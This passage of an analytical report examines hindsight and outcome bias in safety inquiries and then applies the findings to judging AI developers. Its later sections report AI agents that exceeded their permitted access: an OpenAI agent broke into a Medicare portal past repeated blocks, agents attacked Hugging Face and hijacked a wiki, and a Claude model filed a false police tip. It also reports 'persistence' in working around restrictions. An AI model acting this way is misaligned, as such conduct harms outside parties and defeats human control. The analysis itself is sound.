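| One more permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times | 1.37 times |
| More than 100 lost or restricted workdays, compared with none | 17.3 times | 2.7 times |

The adjusted figures in the first two rows also allow for the mine's other incidents. Much of the apparent predictive value came from size, measured by hours worked, because large mines have more incidents and more deaths. After adjustment, incidents without injury still have a small predictive value. If the effect multiplies as the model assumes, ten more of them in a year would raise the odds of a death by about 22 percent. An inquiry that lists ten such incidents at a large mine after a fatal accident could easily suggest a much stronger connection.

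Records can also change in response to an accident. A later study by Yorio and others found that mines reported more near misses after a death. The mines may have become more dangerous, or people there may have become more willing to report. In trucking, GAO notes that companies involved in a fatal crash receive an on-site investigation, which may uncover violations that nobody has looked for at other companies. An analyst who pools records from before and after an accident can therefore find more lapses at the firms that had accidents, even if their earlier conduct was no worse.

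*Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates* (Friedman, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) reports that injury rates in underground coal mines were 2 percent higher for every 10 serious violations in a year. But the violations and injuries seem to come from the same year, so some of the violations may have been discovered because of the injuries. This makes the study weaker evidence about prediction than one that follows mines into the next year.

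Predicting deaths at individual mines is harder still. In *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012) built forecasts from records going back to 1983 and tested them on the last quarter of 2010. Their injury forecasts were often better than each mine's recent average. But ranking mines by predicted death rate identified the mines with deaths less well than random selection would have. They considered this a statistical anomaly, which is plausible because only 18 of 1,560 coal mines and 16 of 9,465 other mines had a death that quarter. Among small coal mines, those with more serious violations had clearly higher injury rates, but this relationship was weak and sporadic among large mines and mines for other minerals.

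Airlines have even fewer accidents to study. A 1990s study of what the FAA should publish about airline safety, the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, found "little or no statistical evidence" that incidents, inspection results or enforcement actions predicted accidents at individual American airlines. It also reports a consensus among researchers that even accident rates are of little use for comparing individual airlines. With so few accidents, a real link could easily go undetected. Inspection results might also fail to predict accidents because an airline that fixes the problems inspectors find may become safer than its inspection record suggests.

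## Which procedures reduce these biases, and by how much?

The truck and mine studies limited hindsight bias by using records made before the accidents. An investigator who arrives after an explosion already knows the outcome, but can give part of the judgment to somebody who doesn't. Hiding the outcome in this way is the most reliable remedy. Having people write down how things could have turned out differently has a smaller effect, and warning them about the bias has almost none.

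### Warnings

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested a warning on 109 volunteers, using general knowledge questions such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The volunteers saw 27 questions with the correct answers circled, and estimated the probability they would have assigned to each answer if they had not known it was right.

Fischhoff gave one group only these instructions and also urged another to work hard. He described the bias to the third group, gave an example, explained a likely cause, and asked them to consider how the wrong answer might have seemed right. The table compares the groups' average estimates with those of people in an earlier experiment who had not seen the answers.

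| Group | Probability given to correct answers | Probability given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the answers | 52.6% | 47.9% |
| Knew the answers | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| Knew the answers, urged to work hard | 61.8% | 40.7% |
| Knew the answers, warned about the bias | 63.1% | 40.3% |

For correct answers, the bias was 10.5 percentage points with the warning and 9.6 without it. Each group had only 34 to 39 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But its result fits with Fischhoff's earlier finding that people can't ignore an outcome on request, and with Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case, where the judge's instruction failed.

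A more thorough explanation may work better, at least for a related problem. Fischhoff describes a study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard that gave people false scores for their ability to recognise genuine suicide notes. People kept believing they had or lacked that ability even after the researchers revealed that the scores were fake. Discussing why such beliefs persist largely eliminated them.

### Writing reasons for other outcomes

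Arkes and colleagues had more success in 1988 by making people give reasons. They gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and three possible diagnoses: alcohol withdrawal, Alzheimer's disease and brain damage. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then estimated the probability they would have given it without knowing. Others did the same but also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

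Roese and Vohs report that writing down reasons reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Among the 140 neuropsychologists who were told a diagnosis, those who wrote down reasons were less likely to show the bias (χ² = 4.12). If the two groups were about equal in size and roughly half of all 140 showed the bias, the drop was about 17 percentage points.

Neither the volunteers Fischhoff warned nor the jurors in the flood case had to write down reasons, which may be why the method failed with them. The studies also differ in other ways; for example, a case history gives people more to reason about than a quiz question does.

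Roese and Vohs call considering the opposite "consistently effective" and list studies of it in accounting, political analysis and law. They think it works because people usually stop at the first good explanation, and looking for other explanations reminds them that the same causes could have had different effects.

But some ways of imagining a different outcome can increase the bias. Roese and Vohs give the example of an athlete who would have won if she had trained harder. This thought explains her defeat in a satisfying way, which makes the defeat seem more inevitable. The thought "If the technician had tested the valve, the tank would not have exploded" could have the same effect on an investigator. A better exercise is to explain how the technician could have skipped the test without anything going wrong, as happened at the first plant.

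### Can too many alternatives make the bias worse?

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that asking people for many ways an event could have turned out differently doubled their hindsight bias. In the second experiment, 79 students read a version of Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkas. Some were told which side had won, and then listed two, ten or no ways the other side could have won. They estimated how likely they would have thought that result if they had not been told it.

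| Knew the result? | Alternatives requested | Average probability of that result |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 48.3% |
| Yes | None | 58.2% |
| Yes | Two | 54.3% |
| Yes | Ten | 68.0% |

This happens because people notice how hard it is to think of alternatives, as well as what the alternatives are. Students asked to list ten alternatives managed about nine on average and found the task much harder than students asked to list two. They apparently concluded from the difficulty that there couldn't have been many ways for the other side to win. Someone who thinks of two alternatives easily may assume there are plenty more.

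Two papers support this explanation. In Sanna and Schwarz's *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), people listed four or twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. Listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Small found that frowning while considering alternatives also increased the bias, presumably because frowning feels like effort.

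There are serious reasons to doubt all three papers. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after questions about his work, and that journals have retracted eight of his papers. The eighth was also about how easy people find it to make judgments about the past. The three papers are not known to be among those retracted, but the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) that nobody should rely on them. He examined nine effects from Sanna's studies of this kind, including effects from these three papers. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers usually find, and he knew of no credible replications.

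Schwarz replied that he had no reason to think the patterns would fail to replicate, because they agreed with many other studies of how ease affects judgment. He also said that he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments.

Even if the data are sound, they don't show that listing two alternatives helps. In the table, the estimate after two alternatives is 3.9 points lower than after none. With about 20 students in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of about 5. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three alternatives, partly on the basis of Sanna's work. Following this advice is reasonable because a short list takes little effort, but the danger of a long one has not been established.

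### Hiding the outcome

Hiding the outcome from reviewers should remove the whole effect that the experiments measured, because reviewers can't be biased by an outcome they don't know. That effect can be large. The Dutch doctors' approval of good care roughly halved when they knew about a bad outcome.

Reviewers may still guess the outcome, because people usually ask for a review when something has gone wrong. Mixing in ordinary cases makes guessing harder. In the lawsuit over the missed tumour, for example, several radiologists could read the early X-ray mixed in with many others. The share who noticed the growth would be a much better guide to what the first physician should have seen than the opinion of an expert who had already seen the later X-ray.

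Someone could give engineers the March files from both chemical plants without saying what happened afterwards. That person should first collect the same types of record, for the same months, from each plant. If one file came from an explosion inquiry and the other from routine paperwork, the engineers could probably tell which plant had exploded.

Hiding the outcome also deprives reviewers of any evidence it gives about what the decision maker knew. One solution is to have reviewers write down a judgment before they learn the outcome, then explain any change. If a reviewer then judges the valve decision more harshly, they have to name the new information that justifies the change. The explosion alone is not enough if the technician had no way to know it would happen.

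Some hospital meetings already partly work this way. At a clinicopathological conference, a doctor discusses the possible diagnoses of a difficult case before revealing the final one. At a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors start from a known bad outcome and work back. The first format protects the audience only if they don't learn the diagnosis early, and it works better if they have to commit to a diagnosis of their own.

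### Splitting trials and comparing cases

In a split trial, jurors decide whether the defendant is liable before they hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt. They still know that some harm occurred, since otherwise there would be no lawsuit. In the flood case, for example, jurors would still have known about the flood.

In the experiment with anaesthetists, the patient was injured in both versions of each case, but the severity of the injury still changed approval of the care by about 30 percentage points. Severity had a smaller effect in the study of hospital investigations. These results only roughly indicate how much hiding the severity could help, because neither study tested split trials and jurors may guess at the injuries anyway.

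When reviewers compare cases side by side, they know both outcomes but can see that the decisions were the same. In *No Luck for Moral Luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) found that most people who directly compared a lucky and an unlucky wrongdoer blamed them equally. But in Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the students saw both versions of each case, though not next to each other, and still showed outcome bias.

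More recent evidence is also mixed. In their 2023 experiments on outcomes and blame, Kneer and Skoczeń tested three strategies for reducing hindsight bias and its effect on judgments of culpability. They found that some were very promising, but not all succeeded.

A side-by-side comparison can also make people's judgments consistent without making them accurate. A reader who knows that one plant exploded may overestimate how obvious the danger was at both plants, and so judge both technicians equally but too harshly.

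### Keeping written forecasts

A written forecast protects against the memory distortion in hindsight bias. In another of the 1976 experiments, Fischhoff had people estimate the answers to questions, spend about an hour on other tasks and then try to recall their estimates. Those who had learned the correct answers in the meantime recalled 53 percent of their estimates accurately, compared with 66 percent for those who had not. Of their errors, 72 percent made them seem more knowledgeable than they had been.

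The distortion was greatest for surprising facts. People first gave an average probability of 13 percent to the answer that Aladdin was Chinese. Those who then learned that this was correct remembered having given it 25 percent.

A written record of the original estimate removes the need to rely on memory. An engineer who wrote in February that a valve had a 1 percent chance of sticking can't honestly claim in April to have expected it to stick. The record may not change the engineer's feeling of having expected it, though, just as preregistration made no difference to how much researchers felt they had expected their results.

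A forecast is also most useful when it is one of many. If an engineer gives each of 200 valves a 1 percent chance of sticking, about two should stick, so one failure is no reason to think the forecasts were bad, but ten would be. An inquiry into one accident can make this check only if the company kept its forecasts for the valves that worked.

### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is an exercise for finding weaknesses in a plan before anyone carries it out. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and each person writes down possible reasons for the failure. The team then shares these reasons and tries to improve the plan.

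*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) examined why it might help to imagine that an outcome has already happened. Looking back on an event usually differs from looking ahead in two ways, because the event is in the past and its outcome is certain. The researchers tested these separately. Placing an event in the past made no difference by itself, but treating the outcome as certain led people to write longer explanations, with a higher proportion of reasons that referred to specific events.

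This study measured how much people wrote and what kinds of reasons they gave, not whether the reasons were correct. It therefore does not support the claim in Klein's article that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. A longer list of possible causes is still useful to a team that can check them.

The pre-mortem uses the process that makes hindsight misleading. People can more easily explain an outcome they treat as settled, and explaining it makes it seem more likely. Carroll showed in 1978 that just imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. People who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory was more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

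In a trial by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 people evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did, which fits this account. Lower confidence is an improvement if people start out overconfident, as planners often do, but the exercise could make them too pessimistic about a sound plan. A team that wants a probability as well as a list of risks could also imagine that the plan succeeded and explain why, or get the estimate from people who did not take part.

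A pre-mortem can also create misleading evidence for a later inquiry. Suppose a team lists 30 ways a plant could fail, and one of them happens. Investigators may find the list and conclude that the team knew about the danger and ignored it. The warning may have been specific, but it was one of 30, and the other 29 failures did not happen. If team members also record how likely they think each failure is, investigators can see whether this one stood out beforehand.

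### Reconstructing what people could see

Investigators who can't avoid knowing the outcome often try to rebuild the situation as it looked to the people involved. Dekker recommends doing this in five steps. The investigator sets out the sequence of events in the language of the people doing the work, divides it into episodes, and establishes what the world looked like in each one. Next, the investigator works out what people knew, what they were trying to do and where their attention was. The investigator waits until the last step to describe their behaviour in general terms, such as a loss of awareness.

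At the second plant, such a timeline would include what the technician's screen showed at the time of the skipped test, which alarms had sounded that night and what other jobs were waiting. It would leave out the explosion until the end. Investigators would also need to distinguish information on the screen from information the technician could have found only by opening another page.

Investigators' beliefs about accidents may influence their findings whatever method they use. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, cite a Swedish study in which investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to blame individual error, while those in others paid more attention to working conditions. They also criticise investigations that treat any departure from a rule as a cause, and quote Bourrier's argument that nuclear maintenance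 workers constantly adjust rules, and sometimes break them, to do their jobs. An investigation that uses a timeline to reduce bias would therefore keep much of that bias if it marked each departure from the rules as a mistake.

*Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, by Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, provides the closest experimental support for reconstruction, though it used a much simpler task. One group judged whether blurred photographs contained a person. Another group saw the clear versions and estimated how many of the first group had answered correctly. Knowing what was in the photographs biased these estimates, but the bias shrank when the researchers also showed where people had looked in the blurred versions.

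This suggests that it helps to show a judge what someone was paying attention to, as well as what was visible. But accident investigators rarely know where people were looking, and have to infer it from interviews and records after learning the outcome. In Heraghty and colleagues' more realistic experiment with construction workers, participants proposed fewer remedies aimed at people after reading the account of each person involved. The experiment measured remedies rather than estimates of risk, so it doesn't show that the accounts reduced hindsight bias.

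A direct test of reconstruction would give two groups of investigators the same evidence from an accident and have only one group reconstruct the situation step by step. A third group would estimate the risk without knowing the outcome. If reconstruction works, the group that used it should give estimates closer to the third group's. Until researchers run such tests on realistic cases, combining reconstruction with a blind review is safer than relying on reconstruction alone.

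## How can these distortions enter judgments about AI developers before any disaster?

Nobody judging an AI company today knows whether its systems will cause a catastrophe, so hiding the outcome from reviewers can't help. Similar distortions could still affect the judgment in three ways. People may expect a catastrophe so firmly that they judge the company as if they knew one would happen. They may look for warning signs they learned from disasters in other industries. They may dismiss a lapse because it hurt nobody, which is ordinary outcome bias.

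These ideas have uneven support. Experiments show that a guess can distort people's memories, and that people judge risky decisions leniently when they end well. The idea about borrowed warning signs is an inference from research on how people write and read about disasters. None of these experiments involved AI companies, so applying their results to these companies is a further inference.

### A missing plane and a missing ferry

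*Is There Hindsight Bias Without Real Hindsight?* (von der Beck, Cress and Oeberst, 2019) tested whether people need to know an outcome to show hindsight bias. It used the case of Flight MH370, which disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Within two weeks, 432 people divided 100 percent among four explanations according to how likely they thought each one was. A year later, with the plane still missing, 100 of them took part again. Of these, 42 gave their current estimates and 58 tried to recall their 2014 estimates. The table shows the averages for three of the explanations.

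| Explanation | Current-view group: 2014 | Current-view group: 2015 | Recall group: 2014 | Recall group: what they remembered in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, then a crash | 29.4% | 15.2% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
| Hijacking, then a safe landing | 35.5% | 11.3% | 27.2% | 12.4% |
| Technical failure | 20.0% | 50.2% | 21.0% | 41.3% |

Over the year, people had come to favour technical failure. Those in the recall group remembered giving it about 41 percent, nearly twice their original estimate.

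The researchers called this the most extreme form of the bias, because the recalled estimates did not differ significantly from the other group's current views. But the groups were small, and the true difference behind the nine-point gap for technical failure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points, so people may have kept some memory of their first opinion. Fewer than a quarter of the original participants came back, and they may have been unusually interested in the case.

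A second experiment, with 94 people, compared a suspected cause with a known one. Participants read an invented news story suggesting that a missing ferry had suffered a technical failure. About four days later, they read a second story. In one version, the ferry was still missing but had probably been overloaded. In the other, searchers had found the wreck, and overloading was the cause.

People who read that overloading was probable remembered giving it 42 percent, when they had given it 26. Those who read that it was the cause remembered 46 percent instead of 31. The distortion was about 16 points after a guess and 14 after a known outcome. This is the main evidence that the two distortions are similar in size, but the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points in either direction. For technical failure, the explanation people had first favoured, the distortion was 6 points after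 a guess and 15 after a known outcome, though the overall test found no significant difference between the groups.

Some people who read the definite version were not certain, and the group put the chance of overloading at 85 percent on average. The researchers therefore compared the 20 most certain people in that group, who averaged 97 percent, with the 21 least certain in the other group, who averaged 59 percent. Again they found no significant difference. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible guess can distort memory, but weaker evidence that it does so as much as knowledge does.

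### Could expecting a catastrophe have the same effect?

Hindsight bias applies to AI most directly in people's memories of their own opinions. Someone who became convinced in 2026 that AI will cause a catastrophe may remember having been nearly as worried in 2023, and may remember a developer's early lapse as more alarming than it seemed at the time. A person who became convinced that AI is safe may forget having taken the same lapse seriously. Von der Beck cites a 2005 study by Fischhoff and others that found hindsight bias when people's judgments of a risk had changed, a situation closer to this one than the case of a missing ferry.

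It is a larger step to claim that an expectation changes how people interpret a lapse that happens today. Causal model theory makes this plausible, because someone who expects a catastrophe could search for facts that lead towards it. The expectation may also come from someone else, for example from a published forecast of AI catastrophe. In Pohl's experiments with quiz questions, an answer described as another person's estimate biased people's memories unless it was highly implausible.

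Von der Beck suggests that someone who fears a terrorist attack and guesses that one is coming could grow more and more convinced of it and support unnecessary measures. She also suggests that a guess about what happened could lead the public to blame people without knowing how they acted. She notes that other biases would be involved.

The effect may be weaker for AI. The plane and the ferry had already disappeared, so people had something to explain, but a future catastrophe doesn't need explaining yet. Guessing also reminds people that other things could happen, which should reduce the bias. Von der Beck suspects that a very uncertain guess would have less effect. If so, someone who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance should be less prone to this distortion than someone who is nearly sure of it.

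People's expectations can also reasonably affect what they conclude from a lapse. A lapse with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 5 percent estimate of disaster to about 9.5 percent, as it did for the 200 firms, but it raises a 25 percent estimate to 40 percent. Two readers who start from those estimates therefore disagree about the risk even though they give the lapse the same weight as evidence.

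The expectation should not change the likelihood ratio. If the more worried reader treats the lapse as four times as common at disaster companies, the estimate rises to 57 percent instead of 40, and the extra 17 points come from the worry. If that reader then cites the lapse as independent support for being worried, they have counted the same belief twice. An optimist who assumes the lapse is equally common everywhere, and so learns nothing from it, makes the opposite mistake.

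### Warning signs borrowed from other disasters

People who have read about the Challenger disaster may look for the same things at an AI company, such as tolerated anomalies, waived rules and engineers whose objections never reached top management. They will probably find some, as they would at most large organisations. But investigators identified these as warning signs after they knew the shuttle had been lost.

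In the example of the 200 firms, biased coding raised the likelihood ratio of a serious lapse from 2 to 9. Someone who learned from those files that nine out of ten disaster firms had serious lapses could apply the inflated figure to an AI company. They would have no reason to think they were biased, since they don't know whether the AI company will have a disaster. Blind review of the AI company's file would not correct the error, because the bias came from knowing the other firms' outcomes.

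Comparisons within the AI industry can have the same problem. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident from that year, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and that this incident closely paralleled the events leading to the July attack.

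If the wiki incident came before the July attack, its value as a warning depends on how many other strange episodes OpenAI's agents had been through without going on to attack anyone. It is more relevant than a leaking rocket joint, since it involved the same company and the same kind of system. But the resemblance that makes it easy to see as a missed warning became noticeable only after the attack.

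Some analogies don't depend on warning signs. In November 2026, advocacy groups suing AI companies argued that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. That claim is about what society should permit, so it would be no weaker if small lapses predicted disasters poorly.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

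OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, that it had found "no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. This statement combines facts about the harm with facts about the conduct. Deleting nothing and keeping no access describe how the agent behaved. Reading no patient records may also describe its behaviour, or there may have been none within its reach. If the agent would have read any records it found, the lack of harm was luck.

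OpenAI also said in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. So OpenAI did not rely only on the lack of harm.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, mostly criticised OpenAI's conduct. He called the breach unacceptable (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*) and complained about how slowly OpenAI had revealed it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He ordered a forensic investigation and raised his "extreme concern" with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Open Magazine, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*). The government also set up a taskforce.

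Australian officials took the breach seriously even though it ended harmlessly. This is some evidence against the worry that people dismiss lapses that end harmlessly, but only for incidents that become public. If a company dismisses a lapse because nothing came of it, outsiders may never hear about it.

The complaint about delay shows how hindsight can affect the judgment even without a disaster. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about three months after it happened, and that period has three parts.

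| Period in 2026 | Length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days | OpenAI's security team had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | The team had documented it, but OpenAI had not told the agency |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI had emailed the agency, but the prime minister's office had not heard |

A reader who knows about the breach may see three months of silence and overlook that OpenAI, which found it through a review of "billions" of agent runs, may not have known about it for most of the first two. Failing to notice a break-in for that long is a lapse in monitoring. The lapse in disclosure was the four weeks when OpenAI knew about the breach and didn't tell the victim. The last nine days were mainly the Australian government's delay, though OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox meant for tips from the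 public.

By September, readers also knew about the attack on Hugging Face. In the experiment with sugar estimates, learning about a subject was enough to produce hindsight bias. Someone who had spent the summer reading about agents breaking into websites might therefore overestimate how predictable such a break-in was to OpenAI's staff in June.

### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

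Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the police's complaint that Anthropic took months to tell them. The police also said that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. They made these complaints even though they knew the tip had done no apparent harm.

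The tip was harmless because the site treated it as spam, which neither Claude nor Anthropic had arranged. Claude would have filled in the same form under the same supervision if the tip had reached a detective and wasted a week of work. The spam label affects what Anthropic owes the police, but it is no reason to think better of how Anthropic ran the test.

Anthropic attributed most of the incidents it reported at the time to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. That explanation is about conduct, and people can check it by seeing whether later models stop more often.

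People can also play down an incident by pointing to how the AI behaved during it. In a report on separate incidents during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, but narrow in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and did not coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. Anthropic considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

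These facts are better evidence about future behaviour than the absence of damage. But a company that chooses its measures of severity after an incident can choose the ones on which it did well. Anthropic also reported a less flattering result. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This weakens the excuse that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real.

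### From incidents to predictions

Four nonprofits made the most ambitious attempt to argue from these incidents to the future when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

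Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a list of incidents, including the July attack, the Medicare breach, the false tip and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The plaintiffs then argue that the companies don't fully understand their systems and can't reliably control them. They expect the harm to grow because the systems will never again be as weak as they are today.

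This argument is stronger than the claim that small lapses precede disasters, because it describes how one could lead to the other. If companies keep making their systems more capable without getting better at controlling them, the danger should increase whatever happened in other industries. The incidents support part of this by showing that control sometimes fails. They can't show how often it fails or whether control is improving, because a list of failures leaves out the runs in which agents stopped when they should have.

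The number of those runs could be enormous. The plaintiffs cite reports that several companies were investigating thousands of incidents. Even if a few thousand incidents had all come from the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed, the rate would be roughly one in a million. A list of the worst cases doesn't show that rate, though a low rate is little comfort if companies run agents billions of times and one failure could be catastrophic.

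Public databases of reports about AI failures have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page describes the Medicare breach by what the agent did, which was to bypass repeated blocks and enter non-public areas. This is still a good way to record an incident.

The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. This is an informed guess about AI in general and is not based on the incidents. Readers who have just seen it may be more likely to interpret a false tip to the police as a step towards catastrophe, although nobody has tested whether the complaint has this effect.

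In the Science Media Centre's *Expert Reaction* to the July attack, the computer scientist Albert Zomaya objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system had developed a mind or motive of its own. The wording matters for prediction because an agent with a hostile motive might look for new ways to do harm, while one that pursues an assigned task too stubbornly is most dangerous when something blocks the task. Either could cause a disaster, but preventing it would require different precautions.

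In these incidents, an agent's break-in is evidence about how similar agents will behave, and the company's failure to notice it or to tell the victim is evidence about the company. Neither lapse directly shows whether the company would keep a promise to delay a profitable model.

Emailing Services Australia required little of OpenAI beyond accepting some embarrassment, and one can argue that a company that puts off an easy duty for four weeks may be even less willing to perform a hard one. But easy duties are also easy to neglect by accident, whereas the company's leaders would give their full attention to a decision to delay a major model. Companies can also change after a lapse, as Anthropic says it is doing with its training. Two incidents are too few to show which of these considerations matters more.

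### The argument from private information

The best reply to all these worries is that outsiders have little evidence besides outcomes. AI companies know far more than the public about their test results, their staff's concerns and what their AI agents have already done. Much of the important evidence is actor information, known to the company but not to the people judging it, and a bad outcome can partly reveal it. Telling outsiders to ignore outcomes would favour the companies that disclose least.

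The German wiki incident supports this reply. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Whether or not employees were pressured, outsiders who assumed they had already heard about every serious incident would have been wrong.

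Suppose that in a given year, AI agents at 40 percent of careless companies and 10 percent of careful ones break into an outside system, and that an outsider initially considers a company equally likely to be careless or careful. Learning of one break-in should raise the outsider's estimate that the company is careless from 50 to 80 percent, whether or not the break-in hurt anybody.

Whether the harm is further evidence of carelessness depends on what caused it. If one break-in in 20 does serious damage at both kinds of company, learning about the damage leaves the estimated chance that the company is careless at 80 percent. If careless companies also give their agents more dangerous access, so that one break-in in 10 does serious damage there, the damage raises the estimate to 89 percent. Learning that a break-in was harmless would lower it only to 79 percent. So even when harm is real evidence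 about a company, a lack of harm may be a poor reason to excuse the company.

The reply applies only to outcomes that have happened. An expected catastrophe, however likely, can't reveal what a company knows, and a past disaster at a chemical plant reveals nothing about OpenAI's private files. The reply also weakens as private information comes out. Before the Australian government released its emails, the late disclosure was a reason to suspect that OpenAI had known about the breach for a long time. With the timeline available, people can judge the four weeks directly.

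Counting publicly known lapses is also risky because some lapses stay private. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in its own review, and Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a tip they had never noticed. A company that searches its records and reports what it finds will appear to have more lapses than an equally careless company that never looks.

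## How can an AI developer's lapses be assessed without leaning on a known or imagined outcome?

Assessing a lapse means judging how serious it was, what explains it and what it predicts. Knowing or imagining an outcome can distort all three judgments, so the safest approach is to make each one separately and in writing, before seeing the information most likely to distort it. The steps below combine methods that researchers have mostly tested individually and outside AI.

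*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026, in which the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and called a higher figure plausible. In November, the company said it had met the threshold. A fair assessment of the August statement has to rest on what Anthropic knew in August, though someone who knows about November can easily read the statement as concealment.

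### Log every lapse when someone finds it

The assessors keep one log for all developers and add each lapse on the day somebody finds it. They record the rule or promise, what the developer did, who found the lapse and how hard they were looking. This prevents the selection that makes inquiry reports misleading, because they write each entry before anyone knows what will follow.

Keeping the log takes a great deal of dull work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary of a staff survey. That error belongs in the log, though it will probably never matter to anyone. Assessors also have to record the promises that developers kept, or they can't work out how unusual a broken one is.

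Developers who give evaluators access will have more recorded lapses than those who don't, so a fair comparison needs a similar search at each company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this approach, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one assessment and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### Fix the severity criteria in advance

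Coders then grade each lapse on the rule broken and the risk taken, using a scale the assessors wrote before they had any entries. The scale might look like this.

| Grade | Rule broken | Risk taken, given what the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An informal good practice | Inconvenience or a small loss |
| 2 | A specific public promise | Serious harm to some people |
| 3 | A law or the developer's own safety framework | Many deaths, or lasting loss of control over a model |

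Neither column includes the harm that actually followed, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police would get the same grade even if the site had not marked it as spam. This blocks outcome bias and makes it harder for coders to upgrade a late review to "serious" because they have heard that something went wrong later.

Fixed criteria will fit some new kinds of lapse badly. The assessors can change the criteria, but then they have to regrade every developer's old entries, not just those of the developer that prompted the change.

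A more serious problem is that grading companies only against their own policies would reward the vaguest policy, since it contains the fewest promises a company could break. Coders should therefore also grade every company against one short list of good practices. Writing that list would be hard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control.

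### Hide the company and the consequences

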